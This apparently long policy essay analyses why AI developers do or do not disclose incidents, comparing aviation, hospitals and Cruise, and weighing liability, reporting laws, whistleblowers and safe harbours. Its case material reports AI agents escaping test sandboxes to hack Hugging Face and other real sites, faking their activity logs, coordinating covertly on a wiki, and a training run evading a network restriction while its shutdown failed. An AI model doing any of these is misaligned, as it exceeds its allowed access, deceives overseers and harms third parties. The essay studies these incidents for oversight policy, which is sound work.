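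The inequality starts with someone who has already seen a failure, so it leaves out the choice not to look for one. A pilot who nearly hits a ridge usually knows it because he is there, while a developer finds out about a failure only if it reads its logs. Anthropic had held the records of its April incident for about three months before it went through them, and it then found all three incidents within two days. If Anthropic had stood to bear the victims' losses, it might have looked sooner. But being aboard gives a pilot more than a stake in the outcome. It also lets him see more of his own mistakes, which may explain part of what people credit to shared fate.

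### When the victim can publish

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify the agent's owner, because the company didn't know who it was. The company had also reported the breach to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified itself as the owner five days after the announcement.

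*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a chronology that OpenAI presented in August. When Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI asked it whether OpenAI had been affected too. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's own investigation had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

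If OpenAI had known it was the attacker, it probably would not have asked Hugging Face whether it was safe, so it seems to have been silent from 16 to 19 July because it did not know. The second call also suggests that OpenAI would have told Hugging Face something even if Hugging Face had published nothing. It is much less clear whether OpenAI would have told the public. By 20 July, Hugging Face had filed a police complaint and knew who was responsible, so OpenAI could choose only how to present what had happened.

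OpenAI disclosed the incident gradually. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but left out that this happened three days after the victim's announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions while the investigation continued. The August report disclosed far more, including two internal alerts that the first statement had omitted.

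Most of the other victims did not know they had been affected. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. The Philadelphia police website had filed the false tip as spam, and the police learned that an AI model had written it only when Anthropic told them. If Anthropic had said nothing about these cases, there is a fair chance that nobody would have known. They are the best evidence in the table that developers sometimes disclose what they could have hidden.

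In the four cases where both dates are known, the public found out between one and 14 days after the developer told the victim. Anyone who has learned of a break-in can announce it at any time, as Albanese did after a telephone conversation with Sam Altman, so the developer is better off having its own account ready. The developer's most important decision is therefore probably whether to tell the victim.

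### When a rival discloses first

None of the incidents in the table from before 16 July was public by that date. Anthropic's models had broken into a real organisation in April, Google's had hacked companies in May, and an OpenAI agent had got into the Medicare portal in June. All of these became public within ten weeks of Hugging Face's announcement. The developers' share of the harm had not changed in that time, so a change in something else must have prompted the disclosures.

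OpenAI's statement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs for signs that its own models had reached the internet. The search began two days later and found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems. Anthropic published the result and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Meta disclosed its case six days later. A spokesperson for Irregular, the startup that ran Meta's test, told the Associated Press that the case involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed.

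In the inequality, d was high. OpenAI's report led Anthropic to discover three break-ins it hadn't known about, and Anthropic's report probably helped Meta find, or at least admit, another. The warnings about the Dulles clearance went to an agency that didn't act on them, whereas the AI developers' reports were useful to competitors, who could check their own logs for the same fault and had a reason to do so quickly.

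A developer also has less to lose by disclosing an incident after a rival has disclosed one. Had Anthropic disclosed before 21 July, it would have been the first developer to admit that its models had attacked strangers. After that date, it could compare itself with OpenAI. Anthropic pointed out in its post that OpenAI's models had exploited a new vulnerability to get out, while its own had used a connection that people had left open by mistake. It also noted that its newest model had stopped when it recognised that the target was real. S was probably lower for Anthropic on 30 July than it had been three weeks earlier.

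The collective action problem that Avin and colleagues describe eases in the same way once one firm has disclosed. But OpenAI disclosed only after Hugging Face, which had been attacked and had much less to be ashamed of. If the agents had broken into a company that failed to notice, the disclosures might have started much later.

The developers' decisions were also linked. Irregular ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases and in some of OpenAI's. After Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, Irregular had reason to check its other clients' tests, so Meta could expect someone to connect its case to Anthropic's.

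Irregular's own account is less complete than Anthropic's. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces one case to a fictional target whose name turned out to belong to a real website. But The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) notes that the firm's post-mortem of 14 August does not give the number of tests that ended in a real attack. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, called the document heavy on "marketing spin". The Blaze's article, from 23 August, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as the clients involved. Google is not listed because its case was still secret. Irregular is not well placed to report on developers because it depends on their fees.

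Anthropic found a fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The incident had happened in January, about seven months earlier, and appeared in a set of transcripts that Anthropic's first search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. No victim, rival or journalist had asked about the incident, but METR was about to receive the records, so Anthropic could hardly have counted on keeping it quiet.

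### Journalists and outside researchers

Google confirmed its case 50 days after Anthropic published, when The Wall Street Journal asked about it. By then three competitors had disclosed similar incidents, two of them involving the same contractor's tests as Google's, so a competitor's example was evidently not enough to make Google disclose. Google may have been investigating all that time. It may also have told the three companies privately, which would have given them most of the practical benefit but taught other developers nothing.

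The New York Times' part in the visa case is harder to judge. The newspaper reported the applications before Bloomberg did, but Anthropic had already told the Philadelphia police on 7 October that it planned to publish a report, so the newspaper can at most have sped up its publication.

OpenAI looks worst in a case that isn't in the table. On 4 September a group called Nightingale Collective published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The group had found about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were using the site to share answers to a task. According to the group, OpenAI employees found out about the posts, and a day later the agents' activity fell sharply. OpenAI confirmed the incident after the group's report (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes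 that the company seems to have known for many months.

If that is right, OpenAI noticed a fault, stopped it and told nobody outside, like the firm in the earlier example. The harm was slight. People had edited the wiki only 20 times in the previous ten years, and OpenAI may have thought that posts on a nearly abandoned site were too trivial to announce. But the posts mattered much more as a warning. The agents were active on the wiki in late May, and by July a different group of OpenAI's agents was cooperating in the attack on Hugging Face. If other developers had read about the wiki in June, they might have checked whether their own agents were communicating.

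### Law, reputation and the fear of something worse

Legal duties explain little of this disclosure. Neither OpenAI's statement of 21 July nor Anthropic's of 30 July mentions a legal duty, and the White House did not announce that developers must notify affected parties until 9 October, two days after Anthropic had told the Philadelphia police.

Reputation explains more, at least for Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful developer. It told organisations about break-ins they had missed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it also disclosed in one of its risk reports that it had run those chats while its filters against biological weapons were off. Outsiders had no obvious way to discover this. Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same ones.

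The same report redacts another incident. Anthropic had its model Claude review the text, and Claude judged that the incident was important and that the company could publish it in some form. So even a firm that gains from a reputation for candour may choose which failures to disclose. Meta, which has never relied much on a reputation for safety, disclosed its case within a week of Anthropic's.

A company that searches hard for misbehavior by its models will also look worse than one that doesn't. Anthropic appears in the table more often than any other developer, and it has searched hundreds of millions of transcripts. The table doesn't show whether its models misbehave more often or whether it catches more of their misbehavior. If customers and reporters rank developers by the number of incidents they disclose, a developer that wants a reputation for safety has a reason to search less.

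OpenAI has also volunteered some embarrassing facts. On 20 July, a day before it admitted to the Hugging Face attack, it reported that it had temporarily paused access to a different internal model because the model had got around the company's controls. On 20 September, a model in training got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it. OpenAI disclosed the incident, including the failed shutdown, within about a week.

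The timing makes it hard to tell why OpenAI disclosed what it did. Albanese announced the Medicare breach the same week. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, and the same day the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI may have wanted to be open, or to release all its bad news at once.

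In its October report, quoted in Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, Anthropic warned that the same behaviour could do far more damage as models become more powerful. This is a milder form of the argument from extinction, and it would explain why Anthropic wants other companies to look for such behaviour. Delaying a product costs a company much more than issuing a warning, and on 28 September OpenAI put off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. Managers acted on what the researchers reported, which is good evidence that staff had a motive to prevent harm and that an internal report could change what the company did. It is weaker evidence about reporting to outsiders, since OpenAI could not have delayed a planned release without giving some reason.

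A government laboratory, which has no product to protect, had a similar accident in July. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* describes 122 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) between 25 and 28 July. In ten of them, an agent took action against real people or organisations. The institute's security team noticed the incident on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. UK AISI told GitHub, the software platform its agents had misused, before it published anything. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* gives the publication date as 4 August.

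The institute therefore took seven days from noticing to publishing, compared with six for Anthropic in the case of its three organisations. In this one comparison, having a product to sell did not slow disclosure. The institute noticed much sooner, within three days compared with Anthropic's three months. But it was watching a single short experiment and had deliberately allowed the agents to use the internet, so it had more reason to expect trouble.

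The developers then had to respond publicly. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI acknowledged the institute's incident the same day, along with other incidents at Irregular. In October Anthropic published a fuller account of its model's part, including the unflattering finding that the model was very hard to turn away from the attack once it had begun.

### Radar and server logs

The inequality can include the risk that someone else exposes a failure. Let q be the chance that this happens if the firm stays silent, and X the firm's resulting loss, including the penalty for having hidden the failure. Reporting avoids an expected loss of q·X, so that amount is part of I, the private benefit of reporting.

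In the earlier example, the AI firm that repaired its fault in silence would have gained $200,000 by announcing it, at a cost of $1.1 million. Suppose that exposure would cost it $4 million. It should then disclose if

$0.2 million + q × $4 million > $1.1 million

which requires q to be above 22.5%. If a journalist is already asking questions, q is close to one and the firm discloses. If the only evidence is in the firm's own logs and q is 1%, exposure adds just $40,000 to the expected cost of silence, and the firm says nothing. Its share of the harm is the same in both cases.

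Controllers can see altitude deviations on radar, so these mistakes are likely to be noticed even if pilots don't report them. Pilots may therefore report some of them more because they expect to be caught than because flying at the wrong height is dangerous.

An AI agent that breaks into someone else's system also leaves traces there, but the owner often misses them, as the victims in Anthropic's case did. Even an owner who notices may not know whose agent it was. Hugging Face detected an intrusion while it was happening but could not identify the intruder. An air traffic controller, by contrast, usually knows which aircraft has strayed.

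A few outsiders have started to track agents across the public internet, which is the closest AI equivalent to aviation's radar. An October entry in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, which collects such cases, describes agents searching historical newspapers and lists both the model and its operator as unknown. Transluce also found that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. It reported this to the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt, and could not confidently link the agents to OpenAI. Such reports show developers that outsiders may see their agents' mistakes, but not that outsiders will trace those mistakes to the developer responsible.

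Outsiders cannot see what happens inside a developer's own network, and most near misses presumably happen there. OpenAI had two near misses before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed what it had found and resumed such tests two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

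These alerts resemble the October 1974 approach to Dulles, when people noticed a danger and dealt with the immediate problem but did not see what it meant for the next flight. OpenAI's incident-response leaders didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Nobody at Hugging Face could have known there was anything to ask about, and the public learned of the alerts only in late August.

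Yet OpenAI did report one part of the July near miss to an outsider. On 6 July, the day after its investigators found the damage, it told JFrog, the company whose software the server ran, about the flaw that its agents had used. Software companies have long told makers about flaws privately so that they can be repaired before anyone else hears of them. Such a report takes little effort, embarrasses nobody and goes to the one recipient who can act on it. OpenAI was no more exposed to harm from JFrog's flaw than from its agents' behaviour in general, but it had an established way to report the flaw.

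### Incidents that nobody has disclosed

Tom's Hardware cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in late September. Most had done no harm outside the companies, and many may have been trivial, such as a model that tried to access something it was blocked from and gave up. Even so, the eight cases in the table are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the total. The table includes only disclosed incidents, so it can't show how often developers stay silent.

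The table also makes disclosure look faster than it is, because it includes an August incident that a developer admitted to within a week but not one that the developer will admit to next spring. The longest known delays keep growing as companies search further back. Until September, Anthropic's oldest known break-in was from April, but that month it disclosed the one from January.

Federal reviewers could estimate underreporting in hospitals because they read the patients' records themselves. Nobody has done the equivalent for an AI developer. METR (2026) came closest in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but it worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied. After METR objected that the data were incomplete, OpenAI provided a more comprehensive set in mid-August. The share of serious incidents that a developer has reported to the people affected could therefore be anywhere from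 almost none to most. An auditor could estimate that share by drawing a random sample from the developer's logs.

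## Making developers bear more of the loss, and what that does to reporting

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, almost four months after the company admitted to it. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack. OpenAI's August report had described two internal alerts from the weeks before the attack.

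Staying silent might not have protected OpenAI for long, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the police. But a developer whose victim hasn't noticed anything could see the lawsuit as a reason to say less.

Making a developer pay for harm raises s, its share of the harm, which strengthens its motive to prevent that harm. But victims and prosecutors often learn from a disclosure whom to sue or prosecute, so liability also raises S, the harm the developer expects from disclosing.

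The AI firm in the earlier example bears 10% of a $100 million harm and earns $5 million from the behaviour at fault. A silent repair would lower the chance of harm by 18 percentage points, saving the firm an expected $1.8 million. That is less than the $5 million it would give up, so it leaves the fault alone. If a new law made it bear 50% of the harm, the expected saving would rise to $9 million, and the firm would make the repair.

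Announcing the fault would lower the risk by another two points, so the value of an announcement rises from $200,000 to $1 million. The cost rises too. Suppose lawsuits made up half of the $1 million the firm expected to lose by disclosing, and that half also grows fivefold. The total cost, including $100,000 for the write-up, then goes from $1.1 million to $3.1 million. The firm's net loss from disclosure therefore rises from $900,000 before the law to $2.1 million after it.

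The firm's users gain from the new law because they get the repair, but other developers whose systems have the same fault learn nothing about it. Medicare's refusal to pay for treating certain infections likewise gave hospitals a reason both to prevent them and to hide them.

### The penalty for reporting and the penalty for hiding

A regulator can reduce this conflict by charging less for a failure that the firm reports than for one that it hides. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which the authorities catch only some offenders. Let q again be the chance that a failure comes to light if the firm stays silent. The firm reports if

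penalty for a reported failure < q × penalty for a hidden failure

If the penalty for hiding is $1 million and the chance of being caught, q, is 10%, the firm reports when reporting costs it less than $100,000. A regulator who sets the penalty for reporting at $99,000 gives up almost no deterrence, because a firm deciding how careful to be expects to pay about $100,000 whether it would report or hide. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the authorities benefit by saving the cost of detecting people who report themselves, and that those people benefit by facing a certain penalty instead of the risk of a larger one.

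The $1 million is the most that New York can seek for a first violation of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The maximum for later violations is $3 million. A developer violates the Act by failing to report a serious incident, not by having one, so the penalty for a reported failure is zero. If fines were the only cost, a developer would report whenever q was above zero.

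Fines are rarely the only cost. Let L be what the firm loses in sales and lawsuits once the public knows, and suppose at first that L is the same whether the firm confesses or somebody exposes it. With a fine F for hiding, the firm reports if

L < q × (F + L), which is the same as L < q × F / (1 − q)

| Chance of exposure, q | Largest L at which a $1 million fine works | Largest L at which a $3 million fine works |
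|---|---|---|
| 10% | $111,000 | $333,000 |
| 50% | $1 million | $3 million |
| 90% | $9 million | $27 million |

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $111,000 about every 52 seconds. Almost any incident worth reporting would cost a developer of that size more than $111,000 in lost sales and legal fees, so the fine makes no difference when the chance of exposure is 10%. If that loss, L, were $5 million, the fine would have to exceed $45 million to make a difference.

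A cover-up can also make L larger. If customers and juries punish a hidden failure twice as hard as a confessed one, a firm that sees a 50% chance of exposure is better off reporting, whatever the size of the fine. At a 10% chance, the extra punishment only raises the largest L at which a $1 million fine makes reporting the better choice from $111,000 to $125,000.

This assumes that the firm knows about the failure. In 1994 the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showed that holding companies liable for their employees' crimes can lead them to investigate less, because what they find may help prosecutors. AI developers can likewise choose not to read their logs. Most of the delay in the 2026 disclosures came before the developer had noticed anything.

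### Cruise and the woman under the car

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, concealed part of an accident that it had almost no chance of keeping secret. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise later published the findings of Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it hired to investigate its conduct. The firm found that more than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials, knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise meant to play its full video of the accident in those meetings, but connection problems sometimes prevented this, and nobody from the company said aloud that the car had dragged the woman. Vice's *Cruise Exec Omitted Pedestrian Dragging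 In Summary of Self-Driving Car Incident* reports that a senior executive also left the dragging out of an email to the head of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

Luu, a software engineer who summarised the investigation, writes that the DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in the report that federal rules require 30 days after a crash. He also observes that Quinn Emanuel worked for General Motors (GM) as well as Cruise, and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

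| Consequence | Size | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the injured woman | $8 million to $12 million, according to press reports | The crash |
| Penalty from the federal road safety regulator | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 | A false report |
| Penalty from California's utilities regulator | $112,500 | Withheld information |
| Suspension of driverless permits | All driverless operations in California | The crash and the concealment |
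| GM's withdrawal of funding, December 2024 | Over $10 billion already invested | Several, including cost and competition |

Cruise's fines for concealment came to $2.1 million, much less than the crash itself cost. Its permits were worth far more than either amount. The DMV gave two reasons for suspending them: the cars were not safe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. An earlier case suggests that Cruise might have kept some of its cars running if it had been candid. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine and a passenger was hurt, the DMV asked the company only to halve its fleet. But the October injury was much worse, so the DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had told it everything.

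Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff the next month. When GM stopped funding the robotaxis a year later, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise was losing billions of dollars a year before the crash, so the whole $10 billion can't be attributed to concealment.

Firefighters had lifted the car off the woman, and Cruise had handed or promised the video to several agencies, so q, the chance of exposure, was close to one. Under the self-reporting rule, the company should have told regulators everything immediately. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and found that Cruise was preoccupied with showing the press that the human driver was at fault. Penalties can't correct the behavior of a firm that misjudges its chance of exposure this badly.

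### Strict liability

Under strict liability, unlike negligence, a developer pays for the harm its system causes no matter how careful it was. This raises the developer's share of the loss, s, but only up to what the developer can pay.

Strict liability can also make it less risky for a firm to let engineers put warnings in writing. To prove negligence, a victim's lawyer looks for an email from an engineer describing a fault that a manager then ignored. Under strict liability the victim can win without that email, so the firm loses less by letting engineers write it. Internal records can still hurt the firm, because the victim must prove that the system caused the harm, which the developer's logs may show, and a jury that sees the email may add punitive damages.

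Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes a California law signed in September 2026 that imposes civil penalties of up to $1 million per child on social media platforms that negligently harm children. Under this law, a company that studies whether its product harms children may be producing the best evidence against itself.

Payments for harm can be large enough to matter to a company. Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here’s what they passed* (2026) reports that Meta had just announced a $17.1 billion settlement with many states over harm to children. The settlement equals about 38 days of Meta's 2024 revenue and is far larger than the two jury verdicts of March 2026.

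Gabriel Weil's proposal for catastrophic AI risk would worsen the conflict between liability and reporting. Because nobody could collect damages after the worst disasters, he wants courts to award punitive damages for smaller harms that revealed a risk of something much worse. Developers would then have a reason to prevent catastrophes, because they would face damages while they could still pay them. But the more alarming a small failure was, the more it would cost a developer to admit it, and other developers most need to hear about the alarming failures.

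### Insurance

Insurance lowers s, because the insurer pays for much of the harm. A good insurer can restore some of the motive to prevent harm by charging careless customers more or by refusing to cover them until they improve. How insurance affects reporting depends on who investigates accidents.

Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers, warn that insurers and their customers sometimes find lawyers more useful than safety engineers for limiting liability. Firms then hide forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout and colleagues see signs of this in cyber insurance and expect the same with AI.

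Direct evidence for the cyber case comes from a 2023 study by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, based on more than 60 interviews with people who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often take charge of the investigation to keep its findings confidential under attorney-client privilege. The lawyers may tell the technical investigators not to recommend improvements, and may strictly limit who in the client's own company sees the conclusions. As a result, the company may not learn how to prevent another breach.

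Trout and colleagues suggest that insers make a structured forensic report a condition of settling any major claim. This would raise I, the private benefit of reporting, in the inequality. For a developer with OpenAI's reported $300 million of AI cover, the condition could be worth up to 300 times New York's fine for a first violation. It would not cover near misses, which produce no claim, though insurers could require customers to log those too. The report would go to the insurer, who has no obvious reason to show it to other developers.

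Regulators can impose a similar condition. After Cruise offered to settle with California's utilities regulator in January 2024, an administrative judge ordered the company to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to its request for approval, according to a filing by Cruise (2024). Cruise released the report to the public.

### Laws that require a report

A reporting law adds a penalty for not reporting. It can also reduce S, because a developer that reports stands out less when its rivals must report too.

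| Law | Status in November 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
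| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | In force since January 2026, reports from July 2027 | None; operators report every year | Annual | Users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher |

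The California and New York laws on incidents apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and the heaviest duties and penalties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. O'Melveny, a law firm, notes that only California's attorney general can enforce the $1 million penalty in SB 53. New York's law doesn't let victims sue for violations either, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

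Only the European fine grows with the size of the company. A developer with a turnover of $40 billion could owe $1.2 billion for failing to report, which is 1,200 times the maximum for one violation in California. At a 10% chance of exposure, a fine that large would outweigh up to $133 million in lawsuits and lost sales.

California keeps the reports private. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explanation on an internet forum, says they are exempt from public-records requests and that the state will publish only an annual summary without names. Confidentiality gives a developer less to lose by reporting. But another developer whose system has the same fault may have to wait a year for a summary that leaves out the details it needs. By contrast, Anthropic began checking its own logs two days after reading OpenAI's public statement.

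None of these deadlines makes a developer look for incidents. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer concludes, or learns enough to reasonably believe, that an incident happened. If Anthropic's April break-in had been reportable, the company could have left its logs unread until late July and still met the deadline. An Illinois law, SB 315, may do more about this. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that SB 315 will require independent audits of safety compliance from the start of 2027, and an auditor who reads logs raises q for everything in them.

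SB 53 also lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own published safety framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less in it. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in February that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing a model without the promised safeguards. OpenAI disputes the claim.

The companion-chatbot law requires operators to report how often they referred users to a crisis service and what procedures they follow when users mention suicide. These reports don't show how often the chatbot encouraged users to harm themselves, which is what a company with an engagement-driven product would least like to count. California added to these rules in September 2026 with SB 1119, named Adam's Law, which requires independent child-safety audits and annual risk assessments.

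### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

California's reporting law had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not cover the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local, 2026).

Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Otherwise, there must be harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt in July, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

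The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which might qualify. But the law excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's evaluation as excluded for this reason. That reading can be challenged, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Even so, the state would have had to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

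The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that legislators never meant SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair account of the law, but the law's weakness is that it mostly doesn't require a report until somebody is hurt, while people in aviation learn mostly from events that hurt nobody. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

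New York's shorter deadline would probably not have changed the outcome. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), amendments signed in March brought some of the act's key definitions into line with California's. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI, which opposed it, now wants SB 53 strengthened.

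European authorities did hear from OpenAI, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI. The EU's code of practice calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, whether or not anyone is injured. However, EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with one another. GovAI recommends both for serious cases, and wants reporting laws to cover near misses and incidents during training and testing. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, which would raise q even for developers that never read their logs.

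### The White House demand

In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration's AI framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that notifying victims and repairing the damage was not optional. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the force's head, Jay Clayton, demanded immediate transparency from Anthropic and expected compensation for those affected.

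The statement named no penalty, so developers must guess what would follow if they stayed silent, which might be nothing or might be the loss of federal contracts. It also publicly reprimanded Anthropic, which had come forward by itself, and other developers may have noticed. But the White House said it would not tolerate late reports, and a penalty for lateness that spared prompt reporters would fit Kaplow and Shavell's rule. Congress could replace the statement with a statute. A draft bill from June, which Axios describes, would require large developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal centre and would override state laws on AI development for three years.

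### Protecting the employee who reports

Whistleblower protection lowers S for an engineer, because she is less likely to lose her job. It also raises q for her employer, because more people can safely expose what the firm hides. If protection raised q from 10% to 50%, a $1 million fine would outweigh up to $1 million of other losses, instead of up to $111,000.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected whistleblowers who, according to CalMatters (2025), are employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally.

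This law would probably not help the engineer in the earlier example. She found that a system was giving some users dangerous advice, with total harm of $100 million, but the law's definition of catastrophe begins at $1 billion or 50 serious casualties. Her job also may not include assessing such risks. The law doesn't cover the staff of outside contractors either, such as the firm that ran several of the tests that went wrong in 2026. European rules are broader. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors' staff.

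A reward would raise I, but SB 53 doesn't offer one. America's financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases above $1 million. The engineer needed about $10,500 more to make reporting worthwhile, and an 11% chance of a $100,000 reward would be worth slightly more than that on average.

### Executive pay

Managers decide how a company treats a warning, so a board can try to change the managers' share of the loss directly. After the door panel blew out in 2024, Boeing tied 60% of annual bonuses for executives in its commercial aircraft division to safety and quality. In 2026, California legislators considered a harsher rule for electricity companies, which would have denied chief executives their bonuses in any year when their company started a fatal fire. A deal on the rule collapsed hours before a vote, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

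A utility's chief executive would have had a new reason to dispute what started a fatal fire but couldn't have hidden the fire, whereas an AI developer can hide a near miss. Suppose an executive loses a $2 million bonus for every recorded incident, and q, the chance that a hidden incident comes to light, is 10%. The executive is certain to lose the bonus by reporting an incident, but has only a 10% chance of losing it by staying silent. The board could reverse this by letting executives keep the bonus when they report an incident and taking it back, even years later, if a hidden one emerges. The executive would then lose nothing by reporting and an expected $200,000 by staying silent.

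### Safe harbours

A safe harbour lowers S by reducing or removing penalties for those who report promptly and in good faith. GovAI recommends trying one for AI developers, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting them from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. IAPS also suggests a bond, which developers would pay on joining and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. For a developer with $40 million still on deposit and a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss from hiding an incident would be $4 million, compared with $100,000 under New York's law.

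Suppose a confidential safe harbour cut the expected $1 million of lawsuits and bad press in the earlier example to $50,000. The firm that had repaired its fault silently would then disclose, because the $200,000 benefit would exceed the remaining $150,000 in costs. The firm that earned $5 million from its fault and had not yet repaired it would still not disclose. It would face more than $5 million in costs for a $2 million benefit, because no safe harbour replaces R. For engagement-driven products, most of the incentive to disclose has to come from liability for the harm.

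Trout and colleagues want the government to run an anonymous database of AI incidents modelled on ASRS. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, where America has hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of developers could have lost control of 1,200 hacking agents, so readers might identify the company from a description of the incident alone.

A more basic objection to giving developers immunity is that aviation gave it to people who already had a great deal to lose. A pilot whose penalty the FAA waives can still die in the next crash. A developer may bear only a tenth of the harm it causes, and if it can escape that tenth by filing a report, it has no financial reason to prevent the harm. Trout and colleagues have a similar worry about blanket immunity for developers that meet a certified standard.

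The usual reply is that the law can protect reports without removing liability for the harm. Reynard made this distinction for ASRS, separating use immunity, which keeps a report from being used in enforcement, from immunity to the penalty itself. American law treats air accidents similarly. Nobody may use the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in a suit for damages, but victims' families can still sue the airline and prove their case with other evidence.

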